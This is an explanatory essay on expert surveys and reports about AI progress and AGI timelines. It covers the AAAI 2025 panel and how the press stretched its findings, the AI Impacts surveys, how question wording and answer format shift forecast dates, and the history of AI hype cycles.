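# Expert surveys and reports on AI progress, and the question of hype about human-level AI

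## What are these surveys and reports, and what do they call hype?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across a very wide range of intellectual tasks. Since 2016, and in growing numbers since 2023, researchers, scientific societies and institutes have published surveys and reports on how far AI has come and when, if ever, AGI will arrive. Officials consult them when setting policy, and investors when deciding where to put money. The companies that build AI also make forecasts, and they tend to expect AGI sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that some heads of leading laboratories expect AGI within one to four years, while large surveys of researchers have put comparable milestones decades away. That gap is one reason the word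 "hype" comes up so often in arguments about AGI.

### Four kinds of source

A one-off opinion survey puts a list of questions to many specialists once. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, ran one for the panel report that it published in March 2025. Such a survey shows how opinion in a field is spread at one date, which no single expert can know. Whether the opinion is right is another matter. Nobody has a record of correct AGI forecasts to point to, as Sarma and colleagues observe, and they cite an older analysis in which forecasters tended to place AGI some 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when someone asked them. (The dataset behind that finding was small.)

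Surveys usually summarize the answers with a median forecast, the middle value when the answers are put in order. If five people expect AGI in 2030, 2035, 2045, 2070 and 2200, the median is 2045. The average is 2076, because one very late answer raises it. Such outliers affect the median much less, but a reader who sees only "2045" cannot tell that the forecasts differ by up to 170 years.

People who don't reply can also skew a survey's results. Suppose a survey goes to 1,000 researchers, 200 answer, and 150 of those, or 75%, expect AGI within twenty years. If enthusiasts were more likely to respond, the share among the other 800 might be only 40%, which would make the figure for the whole thousand 47%. This error, called non-response bias, can make a survey's estimate too high or too low, and sending the survey to more people doesn't fix it. Evidence about how non-respondents differ from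 respondents helps, but organisers seldom have it in full.

A repeated forecasting panel surveys the same people at intervals. The Forecasting Research Institute published the first results of one, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in November 2025. Because the membership stays largely the same, a shift in the median means that people changed their minds, whereas a shift between two separate surveys may mean only that different people answered. Some of the questions can also be settled within a year or two, so the organisers can score the forecasts. A good score on those is weaker evidence about the distant questions than it seems, because skill at predicting next year's test results may not carry over to an event without precedent.

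In an expert synthesis, specialists read the published research and summarize what they think it supports. The best known is the *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large international group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A good synthesis separates well-supported findings from contested ones, but it adds no new data and goes out of date quickly. The first edition of the report came out in January 2025, and its writers had to issue two updates before the second appeared in February 2026. The RAND review is also a synthesis, though unusually, language models drafted most of its prose. Its four authors found that the drafts sometimes cited papers that did not exist, so they checked every citation. They say the review is not a systematic one, but it gives a useful overview of the arguments. The original surveys are better sources for particular numbers.

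Lastly, some publications compile measurements. Stanford University's annual *AI Index* gathers test scores, investment totals and adoption rates. Many of its scores come from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which let anyone compare two AI systems on the same questions. But developers can tune a model to a particular test or publish only the flattering results. Sarma and colleagues also note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best systems score so close to full marks that the test no longer separates them. AI researchers often repeat the index's figure that 78% of organisations use AI for at least one function, but this does not measure how much they use it or what they gained.

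### How far the threshold moves

A survey that asks when AGI will arrive needs a definition of AGI, and published definitions differ a good deal. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that at least matches the mind of a well-educated adult. They take ten abilities from a psychological model based on more than a century of human test results, give each ability ten points, and count 100 as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and remember them. The team says the score measures human-level rather than "economy-level"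 AI and warns that it does not directly predict automation. A system could therefore reach 100 and still fall short of the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, because it lacked the specialised knowledge that many jobs require. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) objects that measures of this kind leave out parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance.

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) rates AI systems on a scale instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. According to the summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults (better than half of them) across most tasks, and an "Expert" one at the 90th. The systems of about 2024 were one level below "Competent", at "Emerging AGI". A journalist could therefore have accurately written in 2024 that DeepMind's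 scale already classed chatbots as a form of AGI, and also that no AGI in the usual sense existed.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) applied different definitions of AGI to the claim that current systems qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on a ladder of capabilities, psychological test batteries or the speed of learning new skills did not support it, and economic definitions gave no verdict without evidence that machines were replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the results reveal little about the newest systems, but they show how much a verdict can depend on the definition.

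AGI has also been defined by profit. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI firms, points to a reported term in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft that defined AGI as AI able to generate $100 billion in profits. That term may no longer apply. According to Tech Trenches' newsletter article *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026), the two companies rewrote the deal in April 2026 so that OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments no longer depend on its technical progress.

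When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. Neither gave a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, published in *Scientific American* the same month, Musser attributed some of the confusion to people's tendency to merge two scales, how general a system is and how able it is. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic but does nothing else, while the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. Because those models were general, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that AGI came years ago. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who used the term AGI before companies adopted it, has tried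 Astra and finds that it only does things he could do himself, but faster.

The best-known surveys of AI researchers, by the research group AI Impacts, avoid the term. They ask about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labour" (FAOL), which concerns whole occupations. Sarma and colleagues, however, pair AI Impacts' forecast date for HLMI with a looser definition from an older survey, which requires only that machines can carry out most professions as well as a typical human.

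### Three claims under one word

Like AGI, hype has no settled meaning. For *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report for European policymakers, staff at the Centre for Future Generations asked colleagues and outside experts what they meant by the word. Some meant start-ups whose valuations had outgrown their profits, or data-centre spending that had outgrown revenue. Others meant firms that put the AI label on products with little AI in them, and still others meant the promised dates for AI advances. Published definitions range from a mood of intense enthusiasm to any claim about AI's performance that lacks rigorous support. Claims are easier to check than moods, so it makes sense to reserve the word for public claims about what AI can do, or will soon do, that go beyond the evidence available at the time. By that definition, a claim that comes true years later can still have been hype, and a forecast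 that fails badly need not have been hype if the forecaster was candid about the evidence.

People who argue about AI hype often have different questions in mind: what systems can do now, when general intelligence will arrive, and how large the economic effect will be. Tests and trials provide evidence of current abilities. There are only forecasts and extrapolated trends for when general intelligence will arrive. The economic effect appears in statistics on output and employment, often years after the technology does.

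Someone can therefore be right about one and wrong about another. Sarma and colleagues describe a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both may be correct, because the computer scientist is dating the first system with the ability and the economist is dating its consequences, which come later because firms are slow to adopt it. The speed of adoption is disputed. American factories took two to four decades to get sector-wide productivity gains out of electricity, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Sceptics can also be right on one point and wrong on another. In 2023 someone could have said truthfully that AI trailed people at competition-level mathematics, but been badly wrong to conclude that it would trail them for long. The Centre for Future Generations already found it catching up in 2024.

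### Three earlier disappointments

The US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency supported research on the automatic translation of foreign languages for about a decade, but by 1964 they had doubts. That April the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories (Hutchins, 1996). *Language and Machines* (ALPAC, 1966) concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text without human help, and that "none is in immediate prospect" (quoted in Nelson, 1967). It also found machine translation slower, less accurate and twice as expensive as human translation, and recommended tools to help translators instead.

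The report's judgement covered only the machines of the day and their near future, and it was fair, although many people who received the crude output had been content with it because it came quickly. But the report virtually ended American research on machine translation for more than a decade, according to Hutchins's *Machine Translation over Fifty Years*; other accounts say two decades. One of these, reproduced in Earning My Turns' 2008 blog post *can be aptly compared with challenges*, adds that the report had "another and more positive message" about linguistics and computation, which almost no one remembers.

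In Britain, the applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the Science Research Council, which funded university science. In his 1973 report, he concluded that the field had fallen well short of its promises, largely because methods that worked on toy problems failed when there were far more possibilities to search. The report is usually blamed for the loss of public funding for most British AI research in the following years. In *Implications for AI Research*, a history for an AAAI conference, Senator (2026) treats it as marking the first "AI winter", a period of scarce funding and low expectations that he dates from the mid-1970s to 1980.

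Expert systems ended that winter. These programs stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and applied them to new cases, and by 1985 companies were spending about $1 billion a year on them. Some worked well, such as R1, which configured minicomputers for the Digital Equipment Corporation and became a standard example of success. This boom ended without an official report. Customers learned that the programs were unreliable on cases their rules barely covered, could not learn, and cost a great deal to build and maintain, while ordinary workstations overtook the special computers that ran them. Senator adds a reason unrelated to accuracy: the task a program solved was often a small part of the job. Diagnosis takes up little of a doctor's day, so an enthusiast could be right that a program diagnosed well and still overestimate its economic value. A second winter followed, from the late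 1980s to the mid-1990s, and the rule-based methods survived as features inside database software.

### The hype cycle

Gartner, a research and consulting firm, represents episodes like these with a curve of expectations over time, called the hype cycle. An "innovation trigger" attracts attention, and enthusiasm climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations". Disappointment then leads to a "trough of disillusionment". Users work out what the technology is good for on the "slope of enlightenment", and it settles into ordinary use at the "plateau of productivity". Senator placed generative AI, which produces text and images, just short of the peak.

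The curve describes a pattern but is hard to test as a law. Expectations have no agreed unit and the stages have no fixed length, so it is hard to name in advance an observation that would contradict it. A fall in enthusiasm can be read as the start of the trough, and a continued rise as a sign that the peak is still ahead. The curve also seems more accurate than it is because people mostly remember the technologies that reached the plateau.

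Senator proposes a looser scheme than Gartner's, in which a boom can end in three ways. In "disillusionment", funding disappears, as it did for expert systems. In "realism", the boom deflates slowly into ordinary use, without the trough in Gartner's sequence. In an "explosion", the technology meets or exceeds expectations. Senator thinks the internet did this after the excesses of the late 1990s, and he does not rule it out for language models. People who say that AI is "at the peak" are therefore predicting a disappointment, and the curve is not evidence for that prediction.

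## What did the AAAI panel of 2025 find, and how many people does each figure speak for?

*Future of AI Research* (AAAI, March 2025) asked researchers whether public perception of AI matched the technology and whether current methods could lead to AGI. Most of those who answered saw a mismatch and doubted that current methods could lead to AGI. News stories reported the second result, 76%, as the view of 475 researchers or of the whole field. But the survey let people skip subjects, and probably far fewer than 475 answered that question.

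### Who wrote the report

Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher and the outgoing AAAI president, picked 24 experienced researchers to write the report with her. They worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, mostly in monthly calls, with one day in person in January 2025. Another 15 people each helped with a single chapter, including Yoshua Bengio and Google's Peter Norvig on the AGI chapter. Most of the panel were university professors, and a few worked for IBM, Microsoft or Sony. No panel member listed OpenAI, Anthropic or Google as an affiliation, so the panel had some distance from the companies that talk most about AGI, and probably knew less about what those companies were testing internally.

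The first eight of the 17 chapters cover technical subjects: reasoning, factuality, agents, evaluation, ethics and safety, embodied AI (robots and other systems with a body), cognitive science and hardware. The next three cover uses of AI in social programmes, sustainability and science. The last six cover AGI, public perception, the variety of research approaches, research outside the AI community, the role of universities and geopolitics. Each chapter gives the specialists' account of its subject, then summarises what survey respondents thought about it, so the report combines an expert synthesis with a one-off survey.

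Not all the specialists were sceptical about human-level AI. In the chapter on reasoning, Christian Bessiere, Holger Hoos and Subbarao Kambhampati praise the "plausible" reasoning of language models but stress that nothing guarantees it is correct, unlike the output of older programs that prove their answers. They leave open whether reasoning at the level of AGI needs a further breakthrough. In the chapter on embodied AI, Alan Mackworth argues that a system cannot learn to act by reading text or watching video, because it never gets to try anything and see the result. Yet he sees "no intrinsic obstacles" to human-level agents with bodies, and thinks researchers may already have some or even most of the building blocks.

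Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, who led the chapter on ethics and safety, write that AI researchers learned from earlier collapses in funding to avoid speculating about the future and left it to outsiders such as philosophers. This caution may protect researchers from hype, but it may also make them slow to accept that a long-discussed possibility has come closer. Conitzer and Russell write that recent progress has made some formerly futuristic questions current.

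### How many people answered

AAAI staff also surveyed the community, because Rossi wanted to hear from all of it. Of the 475 people who responded, 67% (about 318) gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% (about 90) a corporate research lab. North America accounted for 53%, Asia for 20% and Europe for 19%. About one in five respondents was a student. Rossi's introduction doesn't give the number of invitations, so a reader can't use it to calculate a response rate or judge non-response bias. Rossi does write that more and more AI researchers work for companies, where the expensive hardware is. With so many respondents from universities, the survey may therefore underrepresent the people who work on the largest models.

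Respondents then chose which themes to answer, which narrowed the sample a second time. The report gives the share who answered for three themes, and readers can work out the number for two more from the decimals in the percentages. In the ethics theme, for example, 58.75% named privacy as a pressing challenge. That is exactly 94 of 160 people, and no whole number out of 475 gives the same percentage (279 would be 58.74%). Most of the theme's other percentages also fit 160.

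| Theme | Share of the 475 who answered | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | just over 55% | 262 |
| Perception vs. reality | 36% | 171 |
| Agents | 35%, from the decimals | 167 |
| Ethics and safety | 34%, from the decimals | 160 |
| Embodied AI | 31% | 147 |

The number of people who answered the AGI questions is less certain. If it was within the range of group sizes in the table, 76% would be between 112 and 199 people. AGI may have attracted more interest than any of these subjects, in which case the figure would be higher, up to 361 if every respondent answered.

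### What the 76% agreed to

According to the report's summary, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. Scaling up means training larger models with more data and computing power.

The question is about a method and doesn't mention a date. A researcher who expects AGI in 2032 through a new idea would tick "unlikely", and so would one who thinks AGI is impossible. Another who expects current methods to get there slowly, by 2070, would tick "likely". The 76% is therefore compatible with both short and long forecasts. It is some evidence about whether larger data centres are enough, but very little about when AGI will arrive.

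The phrase "current AI approaches" was also ambiguous at the time. The chapter on reasoning mentions research on "large reasoning models", which developers train to work through a problem in steps before answering. Some respondents might have counted these as a current approach and others as a new one. If a much larger model of this kind turned out to be an AGI, a respondent who ticked "unlikely" would have been wrong under the first reading but could claim to have been right under the second.

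"Unlikely" also covers a wide range of probabilities. If everyone in the 76% gave scaling a 20% chance of producing AGI and everyone else gave it 60%, the average would be about 30%, which a government would have good reason to plan for. If the 76% gave it 2% instead, the average would be about 16%. The published figure doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Other answers suggest what respondents thought was missing. In the reasoning theme, 61.8% said that human-level reasoning would need at least half of its techniques to come from symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic instead of patterns learned from data. About a quarter of the theme's respondents put the share at 75% or more, while 38.2% put it at 25% or below. These shares are hard to interpret because nobody has a unit for measuring how symbolic a system is. Of the people who answered, 79% said that reasoning was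 relevant to their own research. Some of them have a professional interest in scaling being insufficient, just as company heads have a financial interest in scaling, though neither interest makes a view wrong.

Seventy-seven percent of respondents would prioritize designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly, but only a minority wanted to halt AGI research until people could fully control the resulting systems.

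### How the press reported it

News coverage soon dropped the result's qualifications. TechSpot reported that 76% of 475 researchers doubted scaling, which assumes that all 475 answered the question. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, narrowed the subject from all current approaches to language models, although the article itself used the broader wording.

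On 28 March 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, as saying that nobody would reach human-level AI just by scaling up language models. The article added that "a majority of academics in the field" appeared to agree. The AAAI survey is some evidence for that, but its respondents were a few hundred volunteers, about a third of whom were not primarily academics.

Gizmodo attributed the finding to "a panel of hundreds" of researchers and said that the field was pursuing AGI the wrong way. The panel had 25 members, including Rossi. The hundreds were survey respondents, who had not written or approved the chapters. The article therefore presented the opinions of a self-selected group as those of a panel that had deliberated for months.

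Landymore's Futurism article, *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions Into a Dead End*, went furthest. The 76% does not show that the billions were wasted, because a method can be a dead end as a route to AGI and still produce software that people pay for. The article did quote someone who thought the investments in scaling were misplaced, but that was one person's judgement. RTInsights gave the same survey a nearly opposite headline, *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*, by concentrating on the answers about how research should continue.

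Hype usually exaggerates what AI can do. "Dead end" goes beyond the evidence in the other direction.

### Brooks's argument about hype

The chapter on public perception, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, deals with how claims about AI get stretched in this way. Its chair, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, argues that AI has gone through cycles of hype since the 1956 workshop that gave the field its name, and that the current one differs mainly in its audience. Earlier claims circulated in conference papers and scientific magazines, while today's reach everyone through news and social media, and governments now have AI policies. Generative AI is perhaps most people's first encounter with the field, and they have no way to check what they hear.

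Brooks thinks that the word "AI" makes this worse. He borrows a comparison from *AI Snake Oil*, a 2024 book by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. If "vehicle" were the only word for bicycles, rockets, container ships and nuclear submarines, almost any statement about what vehicles can do would be true of only a few of them. In the same way, someone who reads that "AI" detects tumours in scans may wrongly conclude that a chatbot can, when a different program did the work.

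The comparison fits the AI of 2015 better than the AI of today. In 2015, a program that recognised faces did nothing else, whereas one language model now translates, writes software and answers exam questions. Strength at one task still does not guarantee strength at another, but the single word is less misleading than it was, because readers who generalise from one ability to another will be right more often.

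Brooks bases part of his case on history. He writes that forecasts that self-driving trucks would soon displace drivers were wildly optimistic, and he cites the historian Thomas Haigh, who blames the AI winter of the late 1980s on the collapse of a bubble of hype. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), a published discussion from AAAI's 1984 conference, had already described the "deep unease" of people who had been in the field for more than about four years. They feared that expectations were too high and that disaster would follow, and the expert-systems boom ended within a few years.

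AI researchers have also underestimated progress. Conitzer and Russell observe that five years before the report, most of them would have laughed at the idea of steering a leading AI system with plain English instructions, such as to answer as a wise and peaceful person might. Developers now do this routinely. So when researchers think the public expects too much of AI, their opinion deserves attention, but it isn't proof.

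The weakest step in the chapter is its claim that all hype bubbles burst because hype, in essence, goes beyond reality. If hype means claims that exceed reality, it disappoints believers by definition, which doesn't help anyone decide which of today's claims are hype. Brooks does not test any particular claim about language models. He cites Gartner's November 2024 estimate that generative AI had just passed its peak of expectations, although Senator's later estimate put it just short of the peak.

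Brooks is less certain about what researchers should do. He asks whether professional opinion and peer-reviewed papers have any effect on overclaiming when social media rewards attention, but offers no answer.

### What the perception survey measured

About 171 people answered this theme, and 79% of them, or roughly 135, disagreed or strongly disagreed that the current perception of AI capabilities matches the reality of research and development. Brooks summarises this as a belief that the perception is "overblown". Most respondents probably meant that, given the chapter's subject, but someone who thought that the public underestimated AI would also have disagreed with the statement. The statement also didn't specify whose perception it meant, and different groups, such as venture capitalists and nurses, may be wrong about AI in different directions.

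Brooks warns that the respondents to this theme selected themselves. The 135 people who saw a mismatch are 28% of all 475 respondents. That share would be 92% if all 304 people who skipped the theme also saw a mismatch, and about 60% if half of them did. A majority of the 475 may well have seen a mismatch, but the survey can't establish that. The 475 also don't include researchers who never opened the survey.

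A second question was "In what way is the mismatch hindering AI research?" The wording presupposes that there is a mismatch and that it does harm. Ninety per cent of the respondents to this theme, about 154 people, chose one of the harms listed. The most common answer, from 74% of respondents (about 127 people), was that hype drives the directions of AI research. Another 12% said that theoretical research suffers, and 4% that fewer students are interested in academic research.

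The 90% is probably higher because the question was leading. The 74% is more informative, because researchers see for themselves which projects attract money and students, and they know much more about that than about the arrival of AGI. But it still reflects what they believe about their field and does not measure where the money went.

### The remedies

Five questions asked whether the research community should organise something in response.

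| Proposed initiative | Agree | Strongly agree | Printed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educate the public, press and investors about the variety of AI techniques | 45% | 42% | 87% |
| Fact-check claims about AI | 51% | 27% | 78% |
| Hold public debates and publish the recordings | 46% | 28% | 74% |
| Rate the maturity of AI every year for several tasks | 42% | 19% | 61% |
| Keep a repository of predictions and check them regularly | 40% | 29% | 59% |

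The last row contains an error, since its parts, 40% and 29%, add up to 69%, not 59%. Either the total should be 69%, or one of the parts is ten points too high. The parts add up in every other row. The difference is only about 17 people, but it changes the order. The repository was the least popular idea if the total is 59%, but more popular than the yearly ratings if it is 69%.

Hardly anyone who forecasts AGI has a record that others can check, and the repository would do the most to solve this problem. A researcher would enter a prediction with a date and a test, for example that an AI system will pass a named examination by the end of 2027, and others would later mark it right or wrong. Over enough predictions, readers could see who tends to be too early and who too late, including the sceptics. Fact-checking relies on existing evidence, so it cannot settle a claim about 2030. Yearly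 ratings would judge each task separately, which would address Brooks's complaint about the word "AI". However, somebody would have to choose the tasks, and the choice could favour one view of progress.

Education, the most popular proposal, is also the one whose success would be hardest to check.

### The recorded discussions

AAAI did hold public discussions. UMBC's *The Past, Present and Future of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a notice from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, announced a free online session for 16 June 2025 with Hoos, Russell and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. UMBC's *AAAI webinar* (2025) announced another for 19 June, on perception and reality. Brooks was to speak with Thomas Dietterich, Peter Stone and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about language models who had not been on the panel. The programme covered the history of hype cycles, the effects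 of the generative AI boom, and ways to tell real innovation from inflated promises.

Videos with the same speakers appeared months later on AIhub, a website about AI research. *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (AIhub, 2025) presented the AGI discussion on 12 December, and *AAAI presidential panel* (Smith, 2026) introduced the one about perception on 2 January. The videos are probably recordings of the June sessions. If so, citing them as expert opinion from the winter of 2025–26 wrongly implies that the speakers had seen another half year of evidence.

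A third video, which AIhub (2026) published on 9 January, covered reasoning, including why AI models should not imitate human reasoning. The written chapter gives the reasons. People find it hard to reason with guarantees of correctness, and programs that verify computer chips or the safety of communications protocols need to reason well beyond human level. On this view, matching a human mind is the wrong goal for some of the most useful reasoning systems, whatever it would mean for AGI.

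## When do AI researchers expect human-level machines, and why does the wording change the answer?

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled several groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Their median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person by some date between 2040 and 2050. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has since led four surveys with a stricter threshold and a more systematic sample. In the latest, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and the same chance that they could do so for every occupation by 2098.

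### Four surveys in eight years

Grace's team contacts people who have recently published at leading AI venues, rather than picking experts by reputation. In 2016 and 2022 these venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. In 2023 the team added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

| Survey | Answers | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
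|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 and the dates for 2016 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The 2016 sample size and response rate come from Grace's 2018 paper on that survey. AI Impacts published the December 2024 round only in September 2026, and the figures for it come from a report by the Hungarian news site Portfolio. Portfolio also puts the 2022 date for HLMI at 2059, probably because of rounding, since Grace and colleagues place it 37 years after a survey that ran in mid-2022.

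Between the first survey and the fourth, eight years apart, the forecast date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. Forecasters have long placed AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, so an 18-year wait is by itself weak evidence that HLMI is close. The fall from 45 years is harder to explain by this habit.

Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, when the date moved by 13 years in about 15 months, a period that included the launch of OpenAI's ChatGPT. The four extra venues don't seem to explain the shift, because the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave much the same answers as the full sample. Chance also seems an unlikely explanation, since Grace and colleagues found that the difference among respondents who named a year would arise by chance only about once in 10,000 times.

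The same people changed their forecasts much less for particular tasks. In both years the team asked about 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a song that passes for a famous artist's. The forecast date moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, and the average shift was one year. A distant date can shift more than a near one, so some difference is to be expected.

Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 14 years earlier, but the forecasts for 15 of the 18 tasks that the 2016 survey covered moved later. The questions may account for part of this, because the 2023 survey kept every old task, even if AI could already do it. If the 2016 respondents expected AI to first do a task in 2021 and they were right, the earliest date a 2023 respondent could give was still 2023, so the forecast would appear to have moved later.

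In 2023 the combined forecast also gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. A government that plans for unlikely disasters might care more about that year than about 2047.

### Every task, or every occupation?

The survey applies the same standard to tasks for HLMI and to whole occupations for FAOL. In both cases, respondents were asked to ignore anything at which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

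Researchers' date for full automation of labor (FAOL) was 75 years later than their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2016, 104 years later in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. These gaps are surprising because HLMI seems to imply FAOL. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, and a machine that did every task better and more cheaply would do the surgeon's tasks too.

The gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) appears in the raw answers to the 2023 survey, so the statistical analysis did not create it. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis on the AI Impacts website, Adamczewski (2024) reports that among respondents who named a year for a 50% chance, the median was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know its cause,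 but there are several possible explanations.

The definition of FAOL requires only that machines "could be built", and both groups were told to "Think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues contradict this when they write that FAOL also requires economic deployment, although slow adoption by firms would explain a long delay. Some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway, because the word "occupation" brings employers, unions and licences to mind more readily than "task" does. Even so, 2116 is not a forecast of when people would lose their jobs.

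Another difference is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". Someone who feared a world war or a ban on AI could leave that risk out of the HLMI answer and include it in the FAOL answer. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because few researchers can be pessimistic enough about science. In the raw data, the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years and FAOL a 10% chance within 50. A person who held both views, and thought HLMI and FAOL were the same event, would have to put the chance of major disruption at 80% or more, since a 20% chance of undisturbed science and a 50% chance of success in that case give a total of 10%.

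The order of the questions may matter more. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could replace a truck driver, a surgeon, a retail salesperson and an AI researcher. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimate when that would happen. When they reached "all occupations", they already had a hard case in mind and had given it a late date. Nothing similar came before the HLMI question, and it is easy to read "every task" as "most tasks I can think of". This seems to me the most convincing explanation, though it remains a guess. An experiment that gave half the respondents the FAOL question without the occupation questions would settle it.

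Researchers may also expect a long delay between machines that can do every task and machines that can do every job, for instance because a job requires someone to combine many tasks and notice when the plan has gone wrong. Another question in the survey gives a rough check. The team asked how likely it was that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions 30 years after HLMI, and the median answer was 60%. "Vastly better" is a stricter standard than "better and more cheaply". If most respondents think machines will probably meet the stricter standard within 30 years of HLMI, they should also expect FAOL within 30 years, but the 2023 gap was 69 years. A real delay might therefore explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it.

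The choice of question changes the answer by more than half a century, and readers mostly see the earlier date, the one for HLMI. In a small sample of 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, Adamczewski found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

He proposes treating the two questions as two wordings of one, giving them equal weight and publishing a single result. By this method, researchers in 2023 gave a 20% chance that all tasks or occupations would be automated by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. Publishing one result stops people from quoting whichever date suits them. But the weights are arbitrary, and 2073 falls between two groups of answers without representing either very well. He is only moderately confident that merging the questions is an improvement.

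### Asking for a year or for a probability

The wording of the answer also matters. In each survey, the organisers randomly assigned each respondent to one of two answer formats, which the respondent used throughout.

In the "fixed-probabilities" format, respondents estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the "fixed-years" format, they estimated the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, or 10, 20 and 50 years for the occupations. The 40-year period was a mistake in an earlier survey, which the team kept so that the rounds would stay comparable.

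A person with settled beliefs would give consistent answers to both question formats. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years would answer "20 years" when given 50%, and "50%" when given 20 years. In 2023, the fixed-probabilities group put the 50% point for HLMI in 2040, and the fixed-years group put it in 2057. Respondents were randomly assigned and the groups were large, so the format must account for nearly all of this 17-year gap, which was larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

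The effect runs in the same direction for other milestones, and it also appeared in 2016 and 2022. For a machine that could replace a retail salesperson, the median answer in the fixed-years group was a 50% chance by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of respondents gave 2043 or an earlier year for a 50% chance.

One possible reason is that people avoid extreme answers in whatever unit they have to supply. A cautious researcher may hesitate to write "90%" beside any period, yet readily write "50 years" beside a printed 90%. The median answers for HLMI were a 50% chance within 40 years from the fixed-years group and a 90% chance within 50 years from the fixed-probabilities group.

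Neither format is clearly the right one, so the organisers use both and combine the answers. The published forecast of 2047 is a compromise between 2040 from one format and 2057 from the other. Comparisons between rounds are more reliable, because each round mixed the formats in the same way. Even the longer of the two 2023 estimates, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years.

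### From three answers to one curve

No respondent in the fixed-probabilities group wrote anything about the year 2047 in particular, unless by chance. The team calculated it in three steps.

Each respondent gives probabilities for three different years. The team then fits a curve to these three points, which gives that person's probability for every other year. The curve comes from the gamma family, whose members all start at zero and rise towards 100%, with one adjustable number for shape and another for scale. A computer picks the two numbers that minimise the sum of the squared distances between the curve and the three probabilities. Finally, the team averages everyone's probabilities for each future year. The forecast date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

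The last step has an effect that most readers would not expect. In an example with two invented respondents, A is an optimist and B is a sceptic.

| Invented example | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 1.5 years | 10 years | 33 years |
| Respondent B | 15 years | 100 years | 332 years |
| Averaged curve | 3 years | 26 years | 232 years |

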